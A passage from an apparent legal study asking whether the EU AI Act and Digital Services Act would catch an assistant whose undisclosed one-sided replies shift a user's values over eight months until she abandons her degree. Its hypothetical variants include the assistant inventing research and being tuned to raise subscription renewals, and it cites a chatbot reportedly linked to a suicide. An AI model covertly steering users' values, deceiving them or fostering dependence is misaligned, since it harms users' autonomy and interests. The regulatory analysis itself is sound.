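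However, the premise is not always true. People sometimes decide on a value, for example by resolving to stop measuring themselves by their careers. If the user had made such a resolution in the sixth month, an authority could have treated it as a decision.

**Premise 3 is that her later decisions were informed and fitted her new values.** The withdrawal clearly fitted her new values. Whether it was informed depends on what "informed" covers. If it covers only the options and their consequences, she was fairly well informed. She had been a student and knew what remained to be done and what withdrawing meant, although she had heard much more about the benefits of stopping. If it also covers how she acquired the standard she used to judge those options, she was not informed, because she did not know that the replies had been one-sided for eight months.

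One objection to the wider reading is that no decision would ever be informed, because nobody fully knows where her standards come from. Paragraph 79 largely avoids this objection because it concerns only the AI system's effects, which a company can investigate and disclose. It refers to effects on behaviour, but a change in someone's values affects her behaviour once she acts on them. The premise is therefore doubtful under the guidelines, at least for the withdrawal. The premise is stronger in the OPEN variant, where the assistant disclosed its leaning and gave both sides. In FALSE CLAIM, it fails even on the narrow reading if she relied on the invented research, which misinformed her about the likely benefits of finishing.

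Premise 4, that an informed decision which fits a person's values is not distorted, is the weakest as a reading of the Act. Article 5(1)(a) contains no test of whether a decision fits a person's values. If she would have stayed enrolled without the leaning, the withdrawal satisfies the counterfactual test, however well it suits her new values. The premise would also favour more thorough manipulation, because a company could break the law if its system pushed someone into a single act against her values, but not if the system first changed her values until she wanted the act.

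If changing a person's decision were enough to distort it, any good argument that changed someone's mind would count as distortion. The Act avoids this result only because it also requires that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. Whether a changed value leads to a distorted decision therefore depends on what counts as appreciable impairment.

Franklin and colleagues borrow one suggestion from other researchers, that influence distorts a decision when it significantly reduces a person's capacity to guide her actions by her values. This works well for someone who is tricked into signing a contract. It is less helpful here, because the withdrawal follows the values the user held in the eighth month and conflicts with those she held in the first, and the suggestion does not specify which should count. In *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, Boine (2025) considers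 the Act's manipulation provisions too narrow and their assumptions about human rationality flawed. Boine's proposed definition of manipulation, "using someone as a means against themselves", raises a similar difficulty, because the user's earlier and later selves would disagree about whether the assistant worked against her.

It seems better to ask whether the assistant reduced her ability to decide, apart from changing what she wanted. There is little evidence of this in the base version. She did not know about the leaning, and the assistant never presented the opposing case, but she could reason as well as before. An authority might find an appreciable impairment because she lacked some of the knowledge listed in paragraph 79. A court that interpreted the ban narrowly could just as reasonably find her ability intact.

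### Looking for the decision month by month

| Month | What happens in the base version | Is there a distorted decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks for a study plan and gets a workable one, with a remark that a life can be complete without a certificate. | No. She can follow the plan, and one remark is a minor influence. |
| 2–3 | The conversations continue, and the thesis remains unfinished. | Probably not. She had already left it unfinished for six years. |
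| 4 | She describes the thesis as pressure, and the assistant records that the degree causes her stress. | No. Her outlook has changed, but she has not settled on a course of action. |
| 5–7 | The replies build on the note, and she increasingly values calm. | No event stands out. |
| 8 | She withdraws from the university. | Possibly. This is a dated choice between known options, and she might otherwise have stayed. |

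The withdrawal is the only clear candidate for a distorted decision. An authority could also examine her decisions to keep paying for the subscription, which matter most in the COMMERCIAL variant because the company tuned the assistant to raise renewals. But examining the renewals would not address what happened to her education.

Article 5(1)(a) is harder to apply to the change in how she regards her friends, even though losing the wish for company may affect her life more than losing the degree. She never decided to end a friendship, but the distance began to bother her less. If she considered a visit one evening and chose not to go, an authority could try to treat that as a decision, but it would struggle to show that she would otherwise have gone.

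### Whether small nudges add up

The conversation just before she withdrew may have been unremarkable. To connect her withdrawal to the assistant, an authority would have to consider all eight months together.

A calculation illustrates how much this matters. Two or three evenings a week for eight months is roughly 85 conversations. If she begins with an even chance of staying enrolled, and each conversation reduces the odds of staying by 2 per cent, the first conversation lowers her chance from 50 per cent to about 49.5 per cent. Few people would call that a substantial impact. After 85 conversations, the odds are 0.98^85, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a 15 per cent chance of staying. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the effects persist from one conversation to the next.

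The wording of Article 5(1)(a) allows an authority to assess the combined effect of a system's replies. The ban applies to a system that deploys "techniques", in the plural, and does not require each reply to appreciably impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission accepts in paragraph 74 that combinations of techniques can have a compound impact, and describes in paragraph 75 a feedback loop in which manipulation makes people less likely to question false information. This resembles the FALSE CLAIM variant, where months of soothing replies could make the invented study easier to believe.

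The guidelines are less explicit about repeating one mild technique many times. The European Commission mentions cumulative effects in paragraph 92, but as a factor in deciding whether harm is significant. Its remark in paragraph 84 that timing does not matter is about when harm appears. A company could argue that these passages don't cover adding up influences that are each too small to distort a decision. This argument is not very persuasive, because the "technique" is more naturally the systematic leaning than any single reply, and the effect of that leaning is the combined effect of all the replies. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that accumulate, but doubts that in practice it will prevent those that arise from long series of seemingly insignificant conversations.

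Small influences can also compound outside the conversations. Sharma and colleagues argue that when people act on distorted beliefs or values that are not their own, they end up in situations that reflect those distortions. Once the user has withdrawn from her degree, for example, she no longer has a supervisor or classmates to remind her why she wanted it. The researchers did not measure this effect, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. They found that the risk of distorted value judgements usually stayed stable within a conversation, but this is little evidence of what happens over eight months.

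### A changed outlook with unchanged conduct

Another user might have the same conversations and come to the same view of a good life, but finish her degree because her employer requires it. She would attend the same classes and see her friends as often as before, but she would now regard the degree as a burden and get no satisfaction from graduating.

Her values have changed as much as those of the user who withdrew, but she has not taken a different decision. In the ordinary sense of the words, the assistant has not distorted her behaviour. The same is true under Article 5(1)(b), if her conduct really is unchanged.

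The company might still be in breach. The ban applies to placing a system on the market, and the European Commission writes in paragraph 84 that effects on behaviour need not have fully materialised if there is sufficient indication that they are likely. An authority could therefore rely on the risk that other users would withdraw. This approach comes from consumer law and fits the text imperfectly. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm that is "reasonably likely", but it describes a technique banned for its effect as "causing" people to take a decision. In any case, the authority's argument would rest on other people's likely decisions, and the change in this user's outlook would at most be evidence of how the assistant influences people.

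### Endorsing or rejecting the change

Suppose the company discovers the leaning a year later and tells its users. One woman who withdrew from her university is glad she did, and wants to keep her new outlook even though she now knows where it came from. Another woman, who withdrew after identical conversations, feels that the assistant replaced her ambitions with its own preferences, and she re-enrols. Many people would think the assistant wronged only the second woman, or at least wronged her more.

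Neither manipulation ban mentions consent, regret or endorsement, but another part of Article 5 now makes consent decisive. The new point (ba), quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Lawmakers can therefore make a ban depend on consent when they want to. This proves little about manipulation, though, because a person can agree to an image in advance but can hardly agree to an influence she does not know about.

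In its guidelines, the European Commission gives consent a role only before or during the influence, not afterward. It counts consent as a sign of lawful persuasion, and it allows subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the treatment follows the law and medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or her legal representative. An authority can also open a case on its own initiative, even if the user is content and does not complain.

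Her later view could still serve as evidence. If she rejects the change on learning its cause, that suggests she would have decided differently had she known about the assistant's leaning at the time. If she endorses it, that is weaker evidence that she would have decided the same way, because she is judging the change by the values it gave her. Her endorsement would count for more if she had since heard the full case for finishing and still preferred her new outlook. Even then, she might have stayed enrolled if the assistant had been balanced from the start, and the wording of Article 5(1)(a) favours comparing her actual decision with the one she would have made in that case.

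The findings of Sharma and colleagues also suggest caution about treating contentment as proof that nothing went wrong. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted false beliefs that Claude confirmed, including elaborate conspiracy theories, went on believing them. The researchers found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent, but no distorted value judgements. They warn that this is not evidence that there were none, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. It might have detected the case of the woman who re-enrolled if she had gone back and complained to the assistant, but not the case of the woman who was glad.

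### How far the guidelines' remark on values can go

The wording of Article 5(1)(a) better supports the view that a changed value is not itself a distorted decision, although it can lead to one. The main support for a broader view, that distorting someone's values is enough, is the Commission's reference to "value- and opinion-formation" in paragraph 65. But that reference only helps to define a subliminal technique, and an authority would still have to prove that the user took a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

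Paragraph 78 may be more useful to an authority because it concerns the distortion rather than the technique. The European Commission mentions only opinions and beliefs there, but an authority could argue that interfering with values impairs a decision in the same way. The authority could then trace the impairment behind the withdrawal to the first month, without having to find a fault in the user's reasoning in the eighth month. The argument would help with her friendships only if the authority could also identify a decision she made about them.

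## Significant harm when the user feels better off

Even if an authority established that the assistant distorted the user's decision to withdraw from her university, both manipulation bans would apply only if the decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else. In the base version, she says she is happier than she was a year ago, and nobody has reason to doubt her.

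### The kinds of harm and the threshold

The AI Act does not define "significant harm". The closest it comes is a passage in its preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, about harms with "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests". The passage begins with "in particular", so other kinds of harm may also count. Recital 5, in the text published by the Council of the EU, is broader and states that harm from AI may be "material or immaterial". An authority could therefore argue that losing an education is a harm regardless of its effect on the user's health or income.

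That argument would meet some resistance. The European Commission's guidelines list four main types of harm: physical, psychological, financial and economic. Psychological harm covers damage to mental health and emotional well-being, and the Commission acknowledges that it is hard to measure. None of the four types obviously includes an unfinished thesis or a lapsed friendship.

Paragraph 92 of the guidelines lists five factors for deciding whether a harm is significant.

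| Factor | What the Commission considers | The base version |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The degree of harm, with "objective and observable effects" | The withdrawal is observable, but her mood has improved. |
| Context and cumulative effects | The existing situation and the combined effect of several actions | Eight months of replies count together, but the degree had already lain unfinished for six years. |
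| Scale and intensity | The extent of the harm and the number of people affected | Many users may have received similar replies. |
| Vulnerability | Whether those affected are more susceptible, as children are | She has no listed vulnerability. |
| Duration and reversibility | Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while brief and reversible effects may not | Much depends on whether the university would take her back. |

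The authority's case is strongest on duration and reversibility. If the university readmits former students, the company can say that she could re-enrol next term. But she no longer wants to, so the loss may last even though she is free to undo it.

The number of people affected matters less than the table suggests, because the Commission writes in paragraph 91 that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A slight loss to each of a million users would not qualify as significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which describes a way to test models for manipulation, measures harms below the Act's threshold, partly because low-level harm to individuals may become large-scale harm to society.

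The five factors come from other areas of EU law. The Commission cites two Court of Justice judgments on protected natural sites, one about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other about a road scheme in Ireland. In such cases a court can compare a project's effects with the conservation objectives that the authorities have set for the site. Nobody has set such objectives for a user's life, so a court would first have to decide what counts as a loss for her.

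A large effect on someone's life is not necessarily a harm. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the Act's threshold of significant harm with the broader concept of "significant effect" in EU data protection law, which restricts certain fully automated decisions. Its example is political targeting, which could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them. Leaving university is plainly a significant effect, but the company can still deny that it was a harm.

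### Examples on either side of the line

Most of the European Commission's examples of significant harm are severe. They include a chatbot that encourages self-harm, one that sells fraudulent products at great cost to the buyer, and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. Its examples that fall short of significant harm include bruises and temporary discomfort, a music service that matches songs to the listener's mood without playing too many depressing ones, and training exercises that trick employees with fake phishing emails.

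One of the Commission's examples of a harmless system is closer to the test case. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. They suffer some stress and physical discomfort, but the Commission considers these unavoidable and outweighed by the long-term health benefits. It therefore does not judge harm only by how people feel at the time. By the same reasoning, a later loss could presumably outweigh comfort now, and an authority would make this argument about the withdrawal.

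The comparison has limits, because hardly anyone disputes that giving up smoking is good for people. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of chatbots that support patients, suggests that a motivational chatbot with a clear medical purpose can more plausibly be said to serve the patient's best interest. It considers encouragement to follow a clinician's prescribed treatment generally lawful if the encouragement is not manipulative. A court can use the prescription as an independent standard of benefit. Courts and authorities have no such standard for judging whether a general-purpose assistant benefits or harms someone by advising them on whether to finish a degree.

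The COMMERCIAL variant falls between two of the Commission's examples about companion apps. The Commission says emotional dependence that encourages "addiction-like behaviour" can cause significant harm, but it accepts a companion whose humanlike design makes users more engaged without unhealthy attachment. Two or three conversations a week do not look like addiction. The subscription is also unlikely to be a significant financial harm, since she would have paid 160 euros in total, at 20 euros a month.

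The authority's case is much stronger if the user is 15. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists poor academic performance and social difficulties among the consequences of an addictive game for children. Elsewhere it mentions the loss of face-to-face contact and long-term effects on a child's development. It also recommends a precautionary approach when there is uncertainty, because a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. A teenager who gives up a school qualification and stops seeking out friends has suffered the kind of losses the Commission describes, even if she feels fine. The guidelines contain no similar list for a healthy adult.

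### Three theories of well-being

Whether the adult user is worse off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the main answers into three groups, based on pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods.

If well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, the base version seems to involve no harm. The user is calmer than before, and the distance from her friends hurts less. But the theory covers her whole life, and she might bitterly regret the withdrawal at 50. She might also have been even happier with the degree. The eight months provide no evidence of harm, so an authority would need to predict how she will feel later.

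The answer is less clear if well-being consists of getting what one wants. In the first month she wanted to finish her degree and see her friends, and she did neither. In the eighth month she wants calm, and she has it. She has lost something important if her loss is measured by her earlier desires, but almost nothing if it is measured by her present ones.

Parfit gave an example that shows why we shouldn't simply count satisfied desires. Someone makes you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure, then supplies you with as much as you want for life. Every morning you have an intense desire for the drug and can satisfy it at once. Few people would think this improves your life, although it adds thousands of satisfied desires. Parfit suggested that a desire theory should look instead at what a person prefers for her life as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction.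 His suggestion does not resolve the test case, because the assistant may have changed the user's preferences about her life as a whole.

On the third theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Lists of such goods usually include knowledge, achievement and close relationships. The user gave up a thesis she had nearly finished and became less likely to revive her friendships, so she has probably suffered some harm. But she also gained peace of mind, which could be on the list too. A defender of this theory would have to explain why finishing the thesis should count for more than ending years of worry about it.

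The European Commission's guidelines adopt none of these theories. Their reference to emotional well-being fits the first, but their treatment of health and children's development is closer to the third. They give an authority little basis for finding significant harm to an adult who is healthy, solvent and content.

### Preferences that adapt to what is easily had

Philosophers and economists have long had a reason to distrust reports of contentment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He asked why a just society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants when their limited options may have shaped those wants. A person forms an adaptive preference by lowering her wants to what she can easily get. Elster thought this happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately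 training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

The user's change partly resembles the fox's. Finishing her degree was difficult and her friends were far away, and she came to want both less without intending to. But she could still have finished the degree. Elster argued that a person's wish to do something cannot be a product of necessity if she is free to do it or not. The user was free to finish or withdraw, so a lack of alternatives did not cause her preference for withdrawing. Elster also distinguished manipulation by other people from adaptation. The assistant's influence mixes the two, since it encouraged an adjustment she might have made anyway.

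He also suggested that adaptation can be distinguished from learning because a preference adapted to circumstances tends to reverse when those circumstances change, whereas one learned from experience usually does not. Suppose her employer offered her three months of paid leave to write the thesis. If her old ambition returned at once, her contentment was probably an adjustment to difficulty. If she thought the offer over and declined, her contentment would look more like a settled view. The test is imperfect here because eight months of one-sided replies might also produce a preference that lasts.

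The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue that happiness is a poor measure of how people are doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen attributed the widows' answers to the low expectations they had learned as members of a severely deprived group, rather than to better health. He proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, instead of their happiness.

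Martha Nussbaum developed the argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Her examples included malnourished women in southern India who had not thought of their lack of clean water as a wrong until a government programme came to their area. She also saw a problem with Elster's account, since people often benefit from adjusting their wants to reality, as when a child stops wanting to fly like a bird. Nussbaum argued that one needs a view of what people are entitled to in order to tell a bad adjustment from a good one. She offered a list of central capabilities that includes education, relationships with others and the ability to plan one's own life.

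These arguments show that the user could be harmed despite being content, but not that she has been. The people Sen and Nussbaum described lacked food, safety or basic rights, which outsiders could establish without asking them how they felt. The user, who has a job and subscribes to an AI assistant, is not obviously deprived in this way. Nussbaum also wanted governments to secure people's capabilities and let them decide whether to use them. On that view, fasting by choice is different from starving. If the university would readmit the user, she still has the capability to finish, and leaving it unused may not be a loss. It is harder to tell whether eight months of one-sided replies weakened her ability to plan her own life, which is also on Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

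### The objection from paternalism

Many people would find it insulting for a court to tell a healthy 34-year-old that she is worse off than she thinks. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not sufficient reason to compel her to do anything. The objection is strong here because reasonable people disagree about how much ambition and calm matter, and a court that found harm in the base version would seem to be siding with ambition.

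The ban restricts the company, and nobody would order the user to re-enrol or to miss her friends. It could still deprive her of a product she likes, but the loss would be modest, since the company could offer the OPEN version of the assistant instead.

A second reply relies on one of Mill's own examples. An official may stop a man from crossing a bridge if the man does not know it is unsafe, because he does not want to fall into the river. The user did not know that the AI's replies leaned one way, so an authority that intervened would be correcting her ignorance rather than overruling her values. This is a good reason to require disclosure. It is less useful under Article 5, which already covers her ignorance in the condition that something impaired her ability to make an informed decision. If the same ignorance also counted as the harm, the harm condition would add nothing.

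According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, manipulation always involves "process harm", because it subverts a person's deliberation, but it does not always lead to "outcome harm". Article 5 requires a harmful outcome. Lawmakers could have left out that requirement. The new ban on AI-generated intimate images, as Jarovsky quotes it, has no significant-harm condition, and the absence of consent is enough.

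A third reply is that the law often finds harm where the victim feels none. A woman whose financial adviser has secretly taken half her savings is worse off even if she never finds out and enjoys her retirement. Calling this harm does not seem paternalistic, because almost everyone has a use for money, whatever else they value. A qualification is somewhat similar, since it gives the user options she may want later, though she does not want them now. On this reasoning, a court can find that the user lost something useful without deciding that ambition is better than calm. The reasoning is harder to apply to her friendships, which people value for their own sake.

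### Choosing a baseline

If a court looking for harm compared the user's situation in the eighth month with the first, it would find little. She still has no degree, and her friends are as distant as before. She has lost her place at the university but gained some peace of mind. Her other losses appear only in a comparison with what would probably have happened without the leaning, such as finishing her thesis within a year or two. That comparison is better because the ban concerns harm caused by the distorted decision, and a person can lose something she was about to get.

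The court would also need a standard for judging which of the two outcomes is worse. It could use her earlier values, her present values or measurable losses.

**Her earlier values** would make the withdrawal a serious loss, since in the first month she judged her life by what she got done and whom she saw. One reason to use those values is that the assistant had not yet influenced them. But this standard would treat every lasting change of mind as a harm. Someone who worked 80 hours a week and learned from a therapist to care about other things would count as harmed, because she would be judged by standards she had rejected. People's values also change with age, and a court has no obvious reason to keep judging her by the views she held at 33.

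Judging harm by **the user's present values** would respect her as she is now. But the more completely an assistant had changed her values, the less harm a court would find. That seems a poor basis for a ban on manipulation, though her present view still deserves some weight as evidence about her emotional well-being.

**Measurable losses** include income, qualifications, health and, less exactly, time with friends. Suppose the degree would have raised her take-home pay by 200 euros a month for 30 years, or 72,000 euros in all. In the earlier illustration, the conversations reduced her chance of staying enrolled from 50 to 15 per cent. If staying enrolled meant finishing, the expected loss is 35 per cent of 72,000 euros, or 25,200 euros, before subtracting the cost of finishing. A court could reasonably call this significant. If her employer doesn't care about the degree, the financial loss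 might be close to zero.

Friendships are harder to measure. A court could count visits and messages, but the number might hardly change in the base version, because she was already out of touch. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) instead looks for eight AI behaviours that research has linked to psychological harm, including some that may contribute to emotional dependence or displace human relationships. A researcher can identify each behaviour from a single reply, so this approach would help with an assistant that claims to have feelings for its user, but it would probably miss a leaning that only becomes visible over many replies.

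Of the three standards, a court would most likely choose measurable losses, because the European Commission asks for objective and observable effects. This standard also avoids much of the dispute over paternalism. But it leaves out the change that makes the case distinctive, which is that the user now judges her whole life differently. If she had lost no income and the university had kept her place open, a court using this standard would find no significant harm.

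The choice of standard matters more than most of the differences between the variants. In FALSE CLAIM, the invented research makes it easier to prove that the AI used a forbidden technique, but the user ends up in the same position as in the base version. She may be angry if she learns of the deception, but anger alone would be unlikely to count as a significant harm.

An authority could also rely on harm to other people, which both bans cover and which does not depend on whether the user is content. If she had a child who depended on the higher income she gave up, the authority could point to the child's loss. In the test case, the only other people affected are her friends and perhaps her sister, and their losses are probably too small to count as significant harm.

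### Accumulated harm and Krook's argument

Recital 29 includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". The European Commission cites the recital when it discusses cumulative effects under Article 5(1)(a), and it says psychological harm is particularly important partly because it tends to build up over time. A company could argue that the phrase applies only to the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, because it appears just after a passage on them, but the Commission does not limit it in this way.

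Accumulated harm is easiest to show when each conversation does a little damage. A user who goes to bed slightly more anxious after every session may have an anxiety disorder by the end of the year. In the base version, each conversation leaves the user slightly calmer, while the study she doesn't do and the calls she doesn't make build up, barely noticed at the time. An authority could add up these missed opportunities, but it would first need to persuade a court that they were losses.

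Krook argues that although the Act recognises accumulated harm, it is unlikely to prevent the harm that long conversations with chatbots can cause. One of Krook's main examples is a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He was already in despair about climate change, and the chatbot reportedly reinforced his fears. His widow believes he would still be alive without it. Krook accepts that one could read the Act as banning such a system, but identifies several obstacles:

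- The word "purposefully" sets a very high bar, and the company wanted an engaging product, not a user's death.
- The man was already in a fragile state, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.
- An authority would need evidence that the conversations, taken together, led to the harm.

Krook compares the case with the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who had seen large amounts of material about depression and self-harm on social media. The coroner concluded in 2022 that what she had seen online contributed to her death, along with her depression. Krook treats this as a precedent for the idea that many items can together cause a harm that no single one would. The inquest shows that an official inquiry can attribute harm to an accumulation of content, but it is not a legal precedent for Article 5, because a British inquest does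 not decide liability or bind courts in the EU.

The European Commission's guidelines address part of Krook's argument. They do not require human intent or proof that the system was the only cause of the harm; a plausible causal link is enough. Under paragraph 96, a provider is not responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events unknown to the provider. That exception would help a company less if its assistant keeps notes on a user's depression. And if a chatbot drives someone to suicide, the harm is clearly significant. For the cases that concern Krook most, the ban's wording is therefore more likely to apply than the argument suggests, although an authority may still struggle to gather the evidence.

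Krook's conclusion fits the test case better than the argument behind it does. The argument concerns users whose mental health deteriorates, but the user in the base version feels better off. Even if an authority could prove the purpose, the cause and what was said in every conversation, it would still have to show significant harm to a woman who says she is happier, an obstacle Krook does not include.

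*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how the law treats false and misleading AI output, also predicts that the ban will miss output that is accurate but misleading. It gives two main reasons. The first, that the Act covers only intentional manipulation, contradicts the Commission's guidelines. The second, that the threshold for harm is high, is sounder. Without a measurable loss, the company in the base version could probably rely on that threshold even if it lost every other argument.

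## Online interfaces and dark patterns in the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also bans manipulation, and it does not require significant harm, so the user's contentment would help the company much less than it does under the AI Act. But Article 25 applies to fewer businesses and is mainly about how they design their websites and apps.

### What Article 25 forbids

Article 25(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbids providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their online interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair users' ability to make "free and informed decisions". The word "otherwise" suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of impairing that ability, so an authority would probably have to show some effect on it in every case.

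An authority would not have to show that anyone made a different decision as a result, which matters for the user's friendships, where it is hard to find any decision at all. It also would not have to show that the company intended the effect. *DSA Recital 67* describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair choice "either on purpose or in effect", which avoids the AI Act's dispute over whether a habit acquired in training can be "purposefully" manipulative. The recital adds that such practices can lead people into undesired decisions with negative consequences for them. A company could argue from this that a practice nobody regrets is not a dark pattern, but the article itself contains no such condition.

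The base version would meet this standard more easily than the AI Act's. The user did not know that the replies leaned one way, so one can fairly argue that she was not fully informed, whether or not withdrawing was good for her. It is harder to show that Article 25 applies to her case.

### Why a private chat normally falls outside

Article 25 binds only online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. To count as a platform, a service must spread users' information to the public, which the Act takes to mean a potentially unlimited number of people. The company in the test case stores the user's messages but shows them to nobody else. The Act's preamble excludes email and private messaging from the definition for much the same reason. Article 25 therefore probably does not bind the company in the base version or any of the four variants.

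The answer could change if a social network offered the same assistant in its app. The network's operator is already a platform provider, and Article 25 refers to "their online interfaces" without excepting any part of the app. An assistant that replies under public posts, as Grok does on X, is plainly part of the network. But the operator could argue that a private chat window with the assistant is a separate service.

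The Commission's practice on very large services gives that argument some support. It designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which then have extra duties, and it sometimes bases the designation on one part of an app. It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a broadcasting feature, according to datalawgy in *DSA tracker #7*. These decisions suggest that one part of an app can be a platform while another part is not, although they were not about Article 25. The operator's argument would be weaker if the assistant drew on the user's feed or recommended accounts to follow.

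Many assistants also let users publish conversations, which could make the company a platform provider because it spreads information to the public at a user's request. However, the Act leaves out minor features that only make sense as part of another service. This exception probably covers a button that creates a public link, but not a public feed of users' conversations. Even a company with such a feed could argue that the platform is only the feed and does not include unshared conversations.

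### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The extra duties that come with designation apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In November 2026 ChatGPT was the only general-purpose assistant on the Commission's list of designated services, and the Commission had not yet published the designation decision.

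Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function does this and has 159.1 million users in the EU. But ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Someone who asks it whether to finish a degree may never use the search function that led to ChatGPT's designation under the Act.

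The designation does not appear to bring ChatGPT under Article 25. That article is in the Act's section for "providers of online platforms", and the Act treats search engines as a different category. The extra duties for the largest services, set out in a later section, cover both categories but do not include Article 25. On this wording, OpenAI would have to comply with Article 25 only if some other feature of ChatGPT made it a platform.

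### Whether an assistant's words belong to its interface

Even if the assistant in the test case belonged to a platform, an authority would still have to show that the fault lay in the design, organisation or operation of an "online interface". The Commission's decision against X is the best guide to how it applies these words, although that case did not concern AI-generated text.

#### The X decision

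Twitter, now X, used to give a blue checkmark to well-known people after confirming their identities. In November 2022 it began selling the mark to subscribers for $7.99 a month. It kept almost the same badge and the words "This account is verified", but checked much less. In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission calculated that reviewers spent no more than 53 to 79 seconds on an average application. It concluded that the design deceived users into thinking X had meaningfully vetted these accounts.

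The Commission fined X €120 million for its checkmarks and two other breaches, the first fine on a very large platform under the Act, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The checkmarks accounted for €45 million of the fine, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*.

X's companies and its owner, Elon Musk, brought three court actions against the decision on 16 February 2026 (heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). In one of them, the applicants ask the court to annul the entire decision (EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026)). In July the Commission accepted X's plan to remedy the other two breaches, which concerned its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, although the Board for Digital Services, made up of national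 regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026)).

#### The case for including the replies

The Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and does not distinguish between an interface's visual design and its text. In the X decision, the European Commission relied on the text that X displayed as well as on the verification badge.

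An assistant's replies also do much of what menus do in other interfaces. When the user asks what to do about her thesis, the reply determines which options she sees, in what order and with how much encouragement. Without the replies, the interface would be little more than a text box. If Article 25 never covered words, a platform could avoid it by replacing a misleading cancellation page with a chatbot that talked people out of cancelling.

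#### The case against

Recital 67 refers to the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface, which most naturally means how an app is arranged. Article 25(3) lists practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, all of which concern menus and procedures: making some choices more prominent, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to cancel a service than to subscribe.

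In the X decision, the European Commission also distinguished the checkmark from the posts beside it. It assessed whether the checkmark was deceptive, not whether verified accounts' posts were credible or true. This distinction only partly helps an assistant's provider, because users wrote the posts on X, whereas the provider's own system writes the assistant's replies.

A more serious objection is that, if every reply counted as part of an interface, authorities would judge advice about degrees, marriages and religion under a rule about screen design. Lawmakers wrote a separate ban for manipulative AI and limited it to significant harm. Treating replies as part of an interface would make that limit matter much less for assistants that are part of a social network.

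A court could reasonably take a middle position and treat words as part of the interface only when they present a choice about the service itself, such as whether to cancel, pay or share data. Advice about the user's life would then be content, and Article 25 would cover neither the base version nor the invented research in FALSE CLAIM. The authority might do better to focus on the assistant's memory. The company designed a function that records the user's stress and uses the record in later replies, and the authority could criticise that function without deciding whether the advice was good.

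#### Which decisions count

X objected that the European Commission was interpreting "decisions" too broadly by including impressions that users form without deciding anything. The Commission replied that the word has a broader meaning in the Digital Services Act than in consumer law, and that it includes deciding whether an account is authentic. Deciding this is close to forming a belief, so Article 25 may cover more of people's thinking than the AI Act does.

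However, the Commission adopted a legal commentary's description of the protected decisions as those about "all aspects of online platforms". That includes deciding whether to trust an account on X, but not deciding whether to finish a thesis. An authority could instead rely on the user's decision about how far to trust the assistant, which she could not make well without knowing that its replies leaned one way. This is probably the best way to apply the Commission's reasoning to the test case. The violation would then be the undisclosed leaning, and the authority would not need to prove that it changed her values.

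The decision also shows what kind of disclosure might be enough. X pointed to help pages that explained the new meaning of the checkmark, but the Commission found them too far removed from what users saw. According to Fabbri, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate page to reach the explanation. A help page about the assistant's leaning would probably fail for the same reason. In OPEN, the user reads about the leaning in the conversation itself.

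### What Article 25 leaves to consumer and data protection law

Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. "Covered" could mean every practice those laws govern or only those they forbid. The first meaning is more natural and excludes more practices.

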